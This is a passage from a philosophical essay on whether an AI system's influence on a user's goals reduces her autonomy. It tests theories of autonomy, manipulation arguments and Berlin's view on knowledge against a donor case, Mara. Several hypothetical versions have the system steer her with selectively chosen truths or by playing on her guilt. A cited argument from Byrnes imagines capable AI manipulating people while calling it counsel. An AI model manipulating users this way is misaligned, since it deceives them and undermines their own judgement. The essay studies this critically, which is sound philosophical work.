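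Alfred Mele's historical condition depends less on the person's feelings. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, he imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because over the years she has come to value her work above almost everything. Beth is as talented but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values overnight without her knowledge. Beth now endorses her motives and acts on her values just as Ann does. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous with regard to these values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and control her own attitudes and left her with values she cannot shed.

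The standard counterexample to historical accounts is an instant agent, a duplicate of Ann that a freak event assembles from scratch. If people had to develop their values over time to own them, the duplicate would own none of hers, though she thinks and chooses exactly as Ann does. Mele can avoid this result because he requires only that nobody bypassed the person's capacities, and the duplicate has no past in which anybody could have bypassed hers. It is harder to say what counts as bypassing. Mara's parents may have taught her to be kind to animals before she could assess anything, yet nobody concludes that her kindness belongs to them. Opponents of compatibilism go further and argue that ordinary causes are no better than Beth's brainwashing.

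### Responding to reasons

Another group of theories concerns whether a person can recognise good reasons and act on them. A kleptomaniac would steal no matter what reasons he had not to, but an ordinary thief would stop if he saw a police officer. This seems to be why only the ordinary thief is in control of his stealing.

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, use a case called "Villain" to show that this control does not require the ability to do otherwise. Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. Max wants him to do it and has secretly installed a device in Joe's brain that will force him to go through with it if he wavers. Joe doesn't waver, so the device only monitors him. He could not have done otherwise, yet he is plainly to blame. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they conclude that we should examine the process that actually led to the action.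 That process must be the person's own, and it must be responsive to reasons, meaning that if she had sufficient reason to act differently, it would at least sometimes lead her to do so. Joe's ordinary deliberation meets this condition regardless of what the device would have done.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats reasons-responsiveness as an account of autonomy as well as moral responsibility, and raises two objections to it. Othello may have been too jealous to respond to the reasons for thinking his wife faithful, but killing her was still his own act. And someone could manipulate a person's brain so that everything she endorsed was highly responsive to reasons. The requirement that the process be the person's own addresses the second objection, but it brings back the question of what makes something a person's own.

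The theory explains fairly clearly how guilt could have undermined Mara's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bernard Berofsky's observation that many psychologists and psychiatrists think certain inner states undermine autonomy because they persist regardless of what the person experiences. If Mara's guilt was like that, no fact about the shelter could have changed her mind. The selected truths, however, left her able to respond to any fact she heard, so the theory has trouble explaining what was wrong with them.

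### Being determined by the good

Susan Wolf agrees that responsiveness to reasons matters, but thinks the reasons have to be good ones. In *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980) and her book *Freedom within Reason* (1990), she holds that the freedom needed for responsibility is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. In her view, acting on one's values is not enough, because people with terrible childhoods sometimes act entirely in line with their values and still do not seem fully responsible. But she thinks it would be too much to require that nothing outside a person determine what they do. That would include the power to act against all the reasons they have, which Wolf sees no point in wanting.

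This leads to an asymmetry between praise and blame. A woman who sees a child drowning and jumps in deserves praise, even if her understanding and commitment are so strong that she could not have done anything else. But someone whom kleptomania or a deprived upbringing has made unable to act well does not deserve blame for acting badly. On this view, being determined takes away a person's freedom only when it keeps them from the true and the good. If the report leaves Mara unable to go on supporting a badly run shelter, she is no less free than the woman who jumped in.

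Fischer and Ravizza argue that the asymmetry is false. They hold that Joe is to blame for a bad act he could not have avoided. In a parallel case, "Hero", Martha deserves praise for rescuing a drowning child, though she too could not have done otherwise, because irresistible guilt would have made her help if she had thought of not helping. They say Wolf's examples of excused wrongdoing mislead because in all of them the condition that excuses the person also produces the act, whereas Joe's device does not produce his.

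Fischer and Ravizza allow that a weaker asymmetry may survive: when the factor that makes an act inevitable also helps bring it about, people are sometimes responsible for good acts but never for bad ones. They doubt that this does much to relieve the traditional worries about free will. The weaker asymmetry is enough for Mara's case, however, because the system's influence was part of what led her to switch.

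A more troublesome feature of Wolf's view is that we have to know what is good before we can say whether Mara is free. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts accounts that let an autonomous person hold any values she accepts on her own with accounts that require her to be able to correct her values in light of objective ones. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, defends an account based on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values. But people disagree deeply about how much a hen's pain matters. If Mara's autonomy depends on the answer, they will disagree just as deeply about whether the system reduced it.

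### The influence of other people

The theories so far mostly treat other people as a danger to autonomy. Feminist philosophers have long been suspicious of this picture. According to Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* (2024), early feminist writers thought the ideal of autonomy promoted an unattractive "masculinist" conception of the person. Philosophers who defend relational accounts keep the ideal but think people become and stay autonomous through their relations with others. On one version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people need self-respect and trust in their own judgement to form their own point of view, and others can prevent them from developing either.

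Some relational theorists say that a person who lives under another's authority lacks autonomy even if she freely chose that life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the usual objection, that this view counts people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist approves of. The same dispute would arise over someone who decided, freely and after careful thought, to let an AI system settle all her moral questions.

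### Verdicts on Mara's case

The table applies each theory's central condition to the four versions. "Loss" means loss of autonomy with regard to her new goal.

| Theory | 1. Accurate report | 2. Selected truths | 3. Guilt | 4. Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: endorsement | No loss. She wants her concern for animals to move her. | No loss. She endorses her motive, whatever its source. | Loss if she would rather not act from guilt. | No loss. She wants to follow the better judge. |
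| Dworkin: endorsement without interference | No loss. Nothing distorted her reflection. | Loss, if selecting truths counts as interference. | Loss. The pressure distorted her reflection. | No loss. The system put no pressure on her. |
| Watson: values | No loss. She does what she judges best. | No loss. She still does what she judges best. | Loss if she would judge otherwise when calm. | Unclear. She thinks the switch best but cannot defend it. |
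| Christman: non-alienation | No loss. She has no reason to mind how she changed her mind. | Loss if she would disown the goal on learning of the omissions. | Loss if she would disown the goal on seeing how guilt produced it. | No loss if she stays content to have taken the system's word. |
| Mele: no bypassing | No loss. She assessed the figures herself. | No loss. She assessed everything she heard. | Loss if the guilt got around her judgement and she cannot shake it off. | Unclear. She assessed the adviser but not the argument. |
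| Fischer and Ravizza: reasons-responsiveness | No loss. Different figures could have led to a different choice. | No loss. She could have responded to the missing facts. | Loss if guilt would have moved her whatever the facts. | Unclear. She responds to the moral reasons only through the system. |
| Wolf: the true and the good | No loss. She can see what speaks for each charity. | Loss if the omissions kept her from the better choice. | Loss if guilt left her unable to act for good reasons. | Loss. She cannot see the reasons, even if the choice is right. |
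| Relational: self-respect and self-trust | No loss. The report helps her to decide for herself. | No loss. She trusts her own judgement as before. | Loss if the guilt damages her self-respect. | Loss if she stops trusting her own judgement. |

All the theories imply that the accurate report does not reduce Mara's agency. This is strong evidence against the general worry, because philosophers who disagree about almost everything else in the table have no common reason to excuse the report. It also supports the deterministic objection's conclusion about version 1, but not its reasoning, because none of the theories reaches that conclusion on the ground that Mara's picture of the world had already fixed her goals.

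The views split over version 2 because Frankfurt's, Watson's, and Fischer and Ravizza's conditions concern what Mara does with her information. She can meet them even if a system controls which information she gets. Mele's condition against bypassing has the same gap, so he adds a separate requirement that a person's beliefs allow her to deliberate in an informed way. Dworkin and Christman can object to the omissions directly. Wolf can object only if the omissions led Mara away from the better choice, so her view seems to allow a system to steer people with selected truths as long as it steers them toward the better choice.

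In Version 4, the theories differ over whether trusting a good judge can make that judge's conclusion one's own. If it is enough for Mara to endorse her trust in the system, she has lost nothing. If she has to grasp the reasons, she has lost something that the system's being right does not make up for.

Incompatibilists think that nobody governs herself if causes beyond her control determine her motives, so they would reject every row of the table. But they need not say that the report reduced Mara's autonomy. If such causes had always determined her goals, she had no autonomy even before she asked her question.

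## If everything we want has causes, is learning any different from being manipulated?

Mara did not choose the causes of her goals. This fact troubles incompatibilists, but defenders of the deterministic objection draw a more reassuring conclusion from it. Their argument, applied to the accurate report, has four premises.

1. Mara's goals before the conversation came from her picture of the world, together with what she already cared about most.
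2. Both of these came from causes she did not control, such as her genes, her upbringing and whatever she happened to read.
3. Those causes did not take away her agency.
4. The report is one more cause of the same kind.

So the report does not take away her agency either.

Premise 1 allows that beliefs alone do not determine anyone's goals. Premise 2 is hard to deny, and it doesn't depend on strict determinism, because Mara would have had no more control over causes that worked partly by chance. Premise 3 applies compatibilism to her case. The problem is with premise 4, which leaves open what makes two causes the same kind.

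Suppose it means only that Mara controlled neither of them. She didn't control whether the system played on her guilt either, so we can substitute this manipulation for the report in the argument, which then implies that manipulating Mara takes away no more of her agency than informing her does. Anyone who finds this absurd can instead argue that if playing on her guilt took away some of her agency, and her upbringing was a cause of the same kind, then her upbringing took some away too, and premise 3 is false.

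A defender who wants to excuse the report but not the guilt has to find a feature that the report shares with the ordinary causes of Mara's goals and that the guilt lacks. One candidate is that the report gave her evidence she could assess. But if that feature makes the report harmless, the fact that all goals have causes adds very little to the defense. The defender also needs ordinary causes to have this feature, and not all of them do. Mara's parents may have taught her to care about animals partly by explaining things and partly by making her feel terrible when she forgot to feed the cat.

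### Does the idea of manipulation rest on a mistake?

Byrnes doubts that anyone can draw a precise line between learning and manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that the common idea of manipulation assumes a will with no upstream causes. When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict exactly how their hand will move, but we can predict that the coffee will end up in their mouth. We explain this by saying that they want it, and we treat the wanting as the end of the explanation. We think of ourselves this way too, so discovering a cause behind a desire can feel like losing control. Someone who learns that an empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that produces hunger, may feel partly controlled by the hormone.

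On this account, when we say someone was manipulated, we trace their action back to somebody else's free will. If Bob deceives Byrnes about what a button does and Byrnes presses it, people trace the press to Bob's will and regard Byrnes as Bob's instrument. But Bob's wish to have the button pressed has causes too. If we keep tracing, we go past Bob to his biology and surroundings, and never reach an uncaused decision.

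Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. People who get good at changing what others want usually describe it to themselves in flattering terms. He gives the example of *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, a title that doesn't present the book's advice as manipulation.

Byrnes thinks the problem gets worse as AI systems improve. The better a system can model a person, the less coherent it is to ask whether the system respects her agency, because even her deepest desires will turn out to depend on things the system could change. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether the rocks are fulfilling themselves, and Byrnes suspects that increasingly competent systems will come to see humans similarly. A system with a desire not to manipulate people might then manipulate them anyway and classify this as helpful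 counsel.

Byrnes, who wants to build AI that does not manipulate people, doesn't conclude from this argument that manipulation is no worse than learning, though others could use it to support that view.

Several readers replied that the concept of manipulation doesn't require an uncaused will. One commenter described deception using two agents, H and A, who each have preferences. A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H incorrect beliefs, and H acts on them in a way that furthers A's preferences. This description applies regardless of where anyone's preferences came from. It could also cover the selected truths in version 2. If Mara came away thinking that the shelter would hardly miss her money, that false belief led her to do what the system was aiming for.

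Another reader proposed understanding wanting through control theory, the mathematics of systems that regulate something. A system controls for a result if it works to reduce an error signal towards zero, as a thermostat does with the gap between the actual temperature and the one on the dial. We can ask who set the dial without doubting that the thermostat controls the temperature. A third reader called an action most free when its most important explanation ends in the person's own psychology, rather than in their environment or someone else's scheming. That psychology can have earlier causes, as long as they explain less of the action.

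Byrnes replied to the point about control theory that an everyday concept can be an incoherent bundle of associations even when a similar, well-defined concept captures many of them. He sees no point in arguing over whether the everyday concept "really" refers to the well-defined one, and he still thinks most people see wanting as partly uncaused. He said that a particular example, such as the one with H and A, need not mention free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms affects our concepts. He thought the H and A example relied mostly on two other ideas he had discussed, that A is aiming at what H will end up wanting and that an observer who sympathised with H would dislike the exchange. He said he discussed free will partly to make readers take seriously that manipulation might have no precise definition. Even though we can't define a sock mathematically, we can be confident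 that there is something to define, and he doesn't think we can be as confident about manipulation.

These answers leave defenders of the distinction in a fairly good position. They can give up the uncaused will and use a well-defined concept instead, if it captures most of what people object to in manipulation. A different weakness of the account of H and A is that it takes H's preferences as given. If A gives H a new preference, as in Byrnes's example of an AI that brainwashes him into wanting paperclips, H may have no false beliefs, and his actions will suit his new preferences perfectly. The guilt in version 3 could work like this. Even a good definition might not solve Byrnes's own problem, because he also needs one that he can train an AI to care about.

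After a reply from Max Harms, another writer on AI alignment, Byrnes added a note that he might have overstated his claim that plain facts can change what people want. Harms had learned on his way home from work that an accident had closed the road, so he took a detour. He thought this had changed his plan but not his values. He was more worried about an AI that changes how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. But Harms agreed that a series of facts could warp his values, so his distinction gives little support to the view that truths are always harmless. Hearing how caged hens live may have put Mara in the position he fears.

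### Professor Plum and Ernie

Philosophers have long argued about whether manipulation differs from other causes, usually to find out whether determinism rules out free will and moral responsibility. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna, 2014) cites an early example by Richard Taylor. A physiologist has wired a man to an instrument and can give him any volition by pressing a button. The physiologist puts a rifle in the man's hands, aims it at a passerby and presses the button that gives him the volition to squeeze the trigger. Nothing stops the man from doing what he wills, so he meets a simple compatibilist definition of freedom, but Taylor called this "the perfect description of a puppet".

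Later compatibilists gave more demanding definitions, and Derk Pereboom designed his four-case argument to defeat them. In the argument, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts in character, endorses his motives and responds to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them. Buckareff sets out the cases in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*.

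1. **The button.** Just before Plum deliberates, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. They know that this guarantees he will decide to kill White, which he would not have done otherwise.
2. **The program.** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not manipulate him directly.
3. **The upbringing.** Rigorous training at home and in his community made Plum reason this way.
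4. **The ordinary life.** Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible for the murder in the button case. He then argues that no difference between the button and the program could make Plum responsible in one case but not the other. He argues the same about the program and the upbringing, and about the upbringing and the ordinary life. He concludes that Plum is never responsible, and he thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision every time. He thinks it doesn't matter whether other people are among these factors. If a machine that came into existence without a designer did to Plum what the neuroscientists did, Plum would be no more responsible.

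Alfred Mele's zygote argument reaches a similar conclusion in a single step. Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of her deterministic universe, and she wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out that a zygote assembled in exactly the right way will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about because he judges, after rational deliberation, that it is best to do so. Ernie is mentally healthy, self-controlled and well enough informed to deliberate properly. *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns, 2011) presents the argument as follows.

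1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

To defend premise 2, Mele imagines another deterministic universe, in which the same zygote forms in the normal way and Ernie lives exactly the same life. In both universes, he has no say in what caused the zygote, what the rest of the universe is like or what the laws of nature are, so it is hard to see how he could be free in one and not in the other.

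Pereboom and Mele both rely on the claim that manipulation and ordinary causes do not differ in any way that matters. This claim is a problem for the deterministic objection because it can be used to argue in opposite directions. The defender of the objection argues that since people seem to govern themselves in ordinary life, a new cause does no harm. Pereboom starts with the button case, where Plum seems not to govern himself, and concludes that nobody does. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show which case we should start from.

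### Accepting or denying that the cases are alike

McKenna calls a reply to these arguments hard-line if it accepts that the cases are alike but denies that manipulation removes freedom and responsibility. Frankfurt is the clearest example, because he thinks it makes no difference who or what caused a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* quotes him as saying that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for what the character leads him to do.

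McKenna's own hard-line reply is more cautious. He takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order, as De Marco and Cyr (2024) explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the ordinary case, and should be agnostic about it. If Pereboom is right that the cases are alike, she should also be agnostic about the button case. McKenna adds that some new parents and religious converts change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, and that they are the closest real examples of people who remain responsible after such a change.

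This reply protects compatibilism from Pereboom, but it doesn't help show that Mara lost nothing, because it leaves open whether the guilt reduced her agency. The dispute is also mostly about responsibility, while Mara's case is about autonomy. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that when we excuse manipulated people, we are noticing that they lack autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. If he is right, we could hold Plum responsible for the murder and still think the neuroscientists had deprived him of autonomy. McKenna himself suggests that someone manipulated in mid-life is as responsible as anyone else for what she does next, but not for the character she acts from. Mara could likewise be fully responsible for cancelling her payment but not for the guilt that moved her to do it.

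A soft-line reply denies that the cases are alike. Pereboom notes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that defenders of this reply need a plausible condition for responsibility that Plum meets in some cases and not in others. De Marco writes in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that some philosophers think the difference is the presence of a manipulator, while others think it is bypassing, the feature Mele objected to in the case of Ann and Beth.

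A similar case in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019) makes bypassing look like the better answer. A professor wants a talented student to give up her hobbies and relationships and spend all her time studying. After failing to convince her, the professor has neuroscientists secretly change what she cares about. If the arguments had worked, they would also have been a cause of her new goal, and the professor would have had the same purpose, but the student would have had the chance to assess them. If we looked only at whether someone else wanted the change, we could not explain why convincing her would have been better.

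Both answers face awkward cases. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a gentle woman who wakes up with a murderer's values because of a strange electromagnetic storm. She seems no more responsible for killing her neighbour than she would be if psychologists had changed her, yet nobody manipulated her. Ernie's case poses the opposite problem, because Diana, the goddess who designed his zygote, finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Critics of soft-line replies expect that whatever condition a compatibilist proposes, someone will invent a victim who meets it. This may be a serious problem for a general theory of responsibility, but it is less serious for Mara, since a distinction can be good enough for conversations about charities even if it fails in cases like Ernie's.

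The disagreement about Natalie also arises in Mara's case. Suppose that instead of talking to the system in version 2, Mara had read a magazine article that was missing the paragraph about the shelter's small donors because a corner had been torn off. She would have read the same truths and made the same switch. If only a manipulator can reduce her autonomy, then the system reduced it and the torn page would not have. If only the effect on her judgement counts, the two are equally bad for her, or equally harmless. On either view, the system's conduct might still be worse, because a person can do wrong by aiming at a result that would be nobody's fault if it happened by accident.

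Kearns argues that manipulation arguments undermine themselves. If Ernie is unfree at least partly because Diana manipulated him, the argument does not extend to ordinary people, whom nobody designed. If he is unfree only because his actions are determined, Diana is irrelevant, and a compatibilist has no new reason to agree that he is unfree. Pereboom imagines a machine without a designer to argue that Plum can lack responsibility even when nobody manipulates him. But most people would probably want to know what the machine does to Plum before comparing it with an ordinary upbringing.

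Kearns also considers a version without determinism, in which Ernie has a small chance of being incapacitated every few seconds. This never happens, and he does everything Diana planned. Kearns finds it far from obvious that this Ernie is unfree. De Marco and Cyr think that in similar cases of mid-life manipulation, the victim still intuitively lacks responsibility, even though nothing determined her to act as she did. If they are right, manipulation can't trouble us only because it determines what people do. It would then be odd if the truth of determinism settled whether manipulation differs from learning.

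### Is a superintelligence like the laws of physics?

Diana knows what Ernie will do before he exists, and Mara's system might one day know her well enough to predict what each fact would lead her to do. Byrnes thinks such knowledge makes it less coherent to speak of her agency. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* takes the opposite view and defends it by comparing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with physics. A person acts only through physical processes, yet she still has influence over her actions. Likewise, she does not automatically lose that influence when something else foresees her actions, carries them out for her or also gains influence over them.

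The author compares this to a computer running a program. The computer carries out every step, but the program determines the result. The computer has to follow the program, because if it altered a step, it would be running a different program.

The essay acknowledges that people are less self-contained than programs, because different influences can lead the same person to very different lives. It therefore considers all the lives a person could have lived, under every possible influence. Each life depends partly on her circumstances, but the full set of lives depends only on her. We then look for the lives in which nothing has rewritten her brain, some of which may contain no superintelligent AIs or very skilled swindlers. Her decisions in those lives, taken together, show what she would legitimately decide. A superintelligence in the real world cannot influence these decisions without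 making them illegitimate, and for the same reason it can't do much to help her reach them.

It is hard to see how anyone could carry out this procedure for Mara. More importantly, it requires us to decide which influences make a life illegitimate. The author wants to leave this mostly to what the person decides within those lives, but we would need some idea of which lives to trust before we could ask her. The comparison with physics doesn't help us choose, because physics operates equally in the lives we keep and the lives we discard.

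The comparison seems right about foresight. If Mara's sister is certain that the figures will make her switch, and gives her the figures because she asked for them, the sister's certainty doesn't reduce Mara's agency. But a system can also use its foresight to get a particular result. If bringing up the hens doesn't persuade Mara, it can try the tax relief, and if that fails, it can try something else. The laws of physics don't adapt to her objections in this way. Her own judgement is one of the physical processes that lead to her decision, and a system that adapts to every objection she raises can make that judgement matter less to what she decides.

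The commenter who worried about lost skills thought the essay missed the more likely danger. If controlling short-term urges is partly a skill, for example, people who rely on an AI to manage them may never develop it. The author replied that the essay was meant to answer a different claim, that humans naturally become unnecessary in a world that keeps them around. The author argued that people in such a world can still form and express decisions, and that the superintelligence need not hinder their growth.

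This does not really answer the objection. Mara might judge very well in all the lives where she kept practising and still have lost the ability in the one where she let the system decide. People carry out their decisions through physical processes, but they can't ask physics to decide for them, so it has never given them a reason to stop practising. Mara could lose the ability without being manipulated, even if everything the system told her was true and it had no interest in what she chose.

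### Which causes matter?

The deterministic objection defeats the most general form of the worry, that every outside cause of a goal reduces a person's agency. If that were true, Mara would have had no agency left to lose by the time she spoke to the system. People who worry about AI therefore have to explain what was wrong with the particular way the system changed her goals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares theories that take a person's history into account to the way we identify a sunburn. Two burns may look exactly alike, but only the one caused by the sun is a sunburn, even though both have causes. Similarly, we can't tell whether a report and an attack of guilt affected Mara's agency differently just from the fact that both caused her to switch. Someone can still argue that the report was harmless because it was true and left her to weigh it for herself. That may well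 be right, but it is a claim about truth and judgement, and it would need the same defence if determinism were false.

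## Can a true belief make a person less free?

If the accurate report was harmless simply because it was true, then no true belief should ever reduce a person's agency. Many philosophers have gone further and held that the truth always makes people freer. Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a political philosopher at Oxford, disagreed, because he thought that knowledge opens some possibilities and closes others.

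### How knowledge might liberate

The Stoics, a school of Greek and Roman philosophers, thought that false judgements cause most human misery. Epictetus, a former slave, taught that our opinions and desires are up to us, while our bodies, property and reputations are not. Nobody can thwart a person who wants only what is up to him. The Stoics therefore thought that someone who learns what he controls can be free even when he is chained.

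In his *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza argued that an emotion has power over us while our idea of it is confused, and loses some of that power once we understand it. He thought it also helps to see that things could not have gone otherwise. People grieve less over a loss, he observed, once they realise nothing could have prevented it, and nobody pities a baby for being unable to talk. He did not think understanding gives anyone an uncaused will, and in a letter he compared people who believe they have one to a flying stone that becomes conscious and thinks it is flying because it wants to.

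Stuart Hampshire, who defended a modern version of this view in the 1950s and 1960s, was more interested in what a person can do once she has found the cause. Suppose Mara discovers that she distrusts large charities only because one once sacked her father. She had thought she distrusted them because of how they behave. Now she has to ask whether she has any evidence for her distrust. If she finds none, it may fade, and if it doesn't, she can make allowances for it. Neither was possible while she was unaware of the cause.

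This is a good description of what often happens, and it suggests a remedy for version 3. Mara might resist the guilt if somebody showed her how the system had produced it. But the explanation would help only if she could act on it. A kleptomaniac, for example, may know exactly why he steals and still keep stealing.

### Berlin's reply

In his 1964 essay "From Hope and Fear Set Free", Isaiah Berlin asked whether knowledge always liberates. He denied that becoming wiser or more rational is the same thing as becoming freer, but he valued knowledge. Elsewhere he wrote that philosophy should help people to "operate in the open, and not wildly, in the dark", and in the essay he credited the growth of knowledge with the fact that we no longer burn witches or look for the future in the entrails of animals.

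Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, describes Berlin's idea of freedom as the absence of obstacles to the exercise of choice, and contrasts it with renunciation, the mistake of thinking that people become free by giving up their desires. A prisoner who follows Epictetus and stops wanting to leave is no longer frustrated, but is still locked in. Spisiak calls this inner freedom a form of sour grapes.

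Berlin's main argument against Spinoza and Hampshire is that knowledge makes a person freer only if she can act differently because of it, but does not have to. If she had no choice before, knowing more about her situation does not give her one. Someone who learns that she cannot do what she thought she could will stop wasting effort on it. That makes her more rational but not freer, because her other options may be closed too, and Berlin added that she might only imagine she is free at all.

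A person can know about the walls that confine them and still not be free, so knowledge is not the same as freedom. But knowing about the walls does not take freedom away, because they were there before anyone noticed them. Similarly, if Mara learns that her shelter closed last month, she discovers that she lost the option of supporting it when it closed.

Berlin also argued that growing knowledge makes more of what people do predictable, and that this is hard to reconcile with free choice. He considered the objection that a friend will take "I always knew you would be brave" as a compliment, not as a denial of his freedom. Berlin replied that "knew" is an exaggeration here, and that the friend would take the remark differently if it were literally true. This argument persuades only people who already think that a free choice cannot be predictable. Even if they are right, the knowledge only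 revealed that the friend was never free.

Another of Berlin's examples does involve a loss. He thought greater knowledge would destroy some parts of the imagination that rest on irrational beliefs. A woman might paint saints because she believes they protect her village. If someone convinces her they don't, she can still paint the same pictures, but she can no longer paint them as prayers, something she could do before whether or not any saint was listening.

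Learning the truth can also take away a person's confidence. A climber may get up a difficult rock face because she thinks it is easy, then freeze halfway up the next time because someone has told her how hard it is. She is as strong as before and the rock has not changed, so in one sense she has the same options. But agency includes the capacity to act effectively, and she has less of that capacity for now. The nervous speaker who does well only if she believes she will could lose her ability in the same way. These losses are often temporary. With practice, the climber may regain her confidence without relying on a mistake.

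Berlin shows that we cannot conclude that Mara is freer just because she knows more, though he does not show that the truth often makes people less free. He suspected that philosophers equate knowledge with freedom because they assume that all good things must be compatible, which he considered one of the least plausible beliefs that profound thinkers have ever held.

### When others respond to what someone knows

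Berlin's examples involve one person and her own mind. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that ignorance can be an advantage in dealing with other people. Suppose two parachutists land some distance apart and need to meet. One announces by radio that his receiver is broken and that he will wait where he is. His partner cannot argue with him, so she has to do all the walking. If his receiver worked, and she knew it, they would have to negotiate.

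Knowledge can also make someone a target. A robber has no reason to threaten a shop assistant who cannot open the safe. If she learns the combination, she gains an option, but a robber who finds out can force her to use it. Good's theorem does not cover cases like this, because the robber responds to what she knows. Learning the combination would not harm her if nobody else found out.

In 1971 another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, pointed out that public information can prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will ruin exactly one of their fields, at a cost of 10,000 euros, and that each field is equally likely to flood. If they agree to share the loss, each pays 5,000 euros instead of facing a 50% chance of losing 10,000. But if they learn from a reliable forecast whose field will flood before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree. Both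 farmers then lose the option of insuring each other, even though nobody has lied to them or made a mistake.

This is a clearer case of lost freedom than any of Berlin's, but it depends heavily on timing. If the farmers had signed before the forecast came out, the forecast would not have harmed them and might have given them time to move the sheep.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is the data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen (*types of information hazards*). But harm from true information does not always make a person less free. Learning a novel's ending, for example, may make the book less enjoyable, but the reader is still free to read it.

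The Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* lists a few of Bostrom's other types that are closer to the question, including temptation. If a man who has given up gambling learns that the bar next door has a slot machine, he gains an option but perhaps loses some control over what he does. Counting his options would therefore be the wrong way to measure his agency.

A true belief can also damage things whose value depends on what people believe. Once Mara knows about the hens, she can still support the shelter, but she can't do it in the belief that no other animals need her money more. Losing the option to act in ignorance matters only where someone had reason to value not knowing, as with a surprise party. Otherwise even reading a bus timetable would make people less free, because learning any truth removes the option of acting in ignorance of it.

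### Predictions that change what they predict

People can also respond to what they learn about themselves. If a system tells Mara that she will still be supporting the shelter next year, she may stop just to prove it wrong. If she is contrary enough to do the opposite of whatever it predicts, no yes-or-no prediction it gives her can be true.

In a 1954 paper on election forecasts, Herbert Simon showed that a forecaster can often avoid this problem by allowing for people's reactions. Suppose the system announces a probability p that Mara will stay, and let f(p) be the actual probability that she stays after hearing it. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. At least one accurate forecast exists as long as small changes in p never cause sudden jumps in f(p). For example, if f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, a higher forecast makes her less likely to stay. The accurate forecast is 60 per cent, because 0.9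 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

There may also be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose a forecaster tells a student that she has a 20 per cent chance of passing an exam. She becomes discouraged and hardly studies, so her chance really is 20 per cent. If he had told her 80 per cent, she would have worked hard, and her chance would really have been 80 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not settle which one he should give her, and his choice determines her chance of passing.

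The low forecast does not remove any of the student's options, since she could still study after hearing it. But it lowers her confidence, which lowers her chance of passing. Hampshire's remedy may work here, because the harm came from knowing the forecast without knowing how it comes true. If somebody explains that to her, she can decide to study anyway, and the forecast will then be false.

### People who would rather not know

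Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited disorder that gradually damages movement, thinking and behaviour. Each child of someone who carries the gene variant has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and symptoms usually begin in midlife. Some centres began offering predictive testing in 1986 by tracing markers near the gene, and a direct test followed in 1993.

In one questionnaire survey of 155 people at 50 per cent risk, 63.2 per cent had said they would take such a test even if there was no treatment. *Attitudes towards predictive testing in Huntington's disease* (Evers-Kiebooms, Cassiman and van den Berghe, 1987) found that fewer of the at-risk people it surveyed in Belgium planned to take the test than in many earlier studies.

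Far fewer people took the test than these answers suggested. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 Years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, collected anonymised records of 9,407 predictive tests at 23 British centres between 1993 and 2014. They estimated that 17.4 per cent of people at 50 per cent risk had taken the test between 1994 and 2014. According to *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, a paper about testing for a bone disease, some people who had intended to take the Huntington's test never did, but those who had not intended to take it never changed their minds.

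These figures don't show that more than four in five people refused the truth. The survey and the British records cover different people, and Baig and colleagues had to estimate the number at risk from how common the disease is. The people they counted as untested may include some who didn't know they were at risk and others who took the test later. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* describes a study with more direct evidence of refusal. The study followed 1,001 people at risk between 1999 and 2008, all of whom had chosen not to find out.

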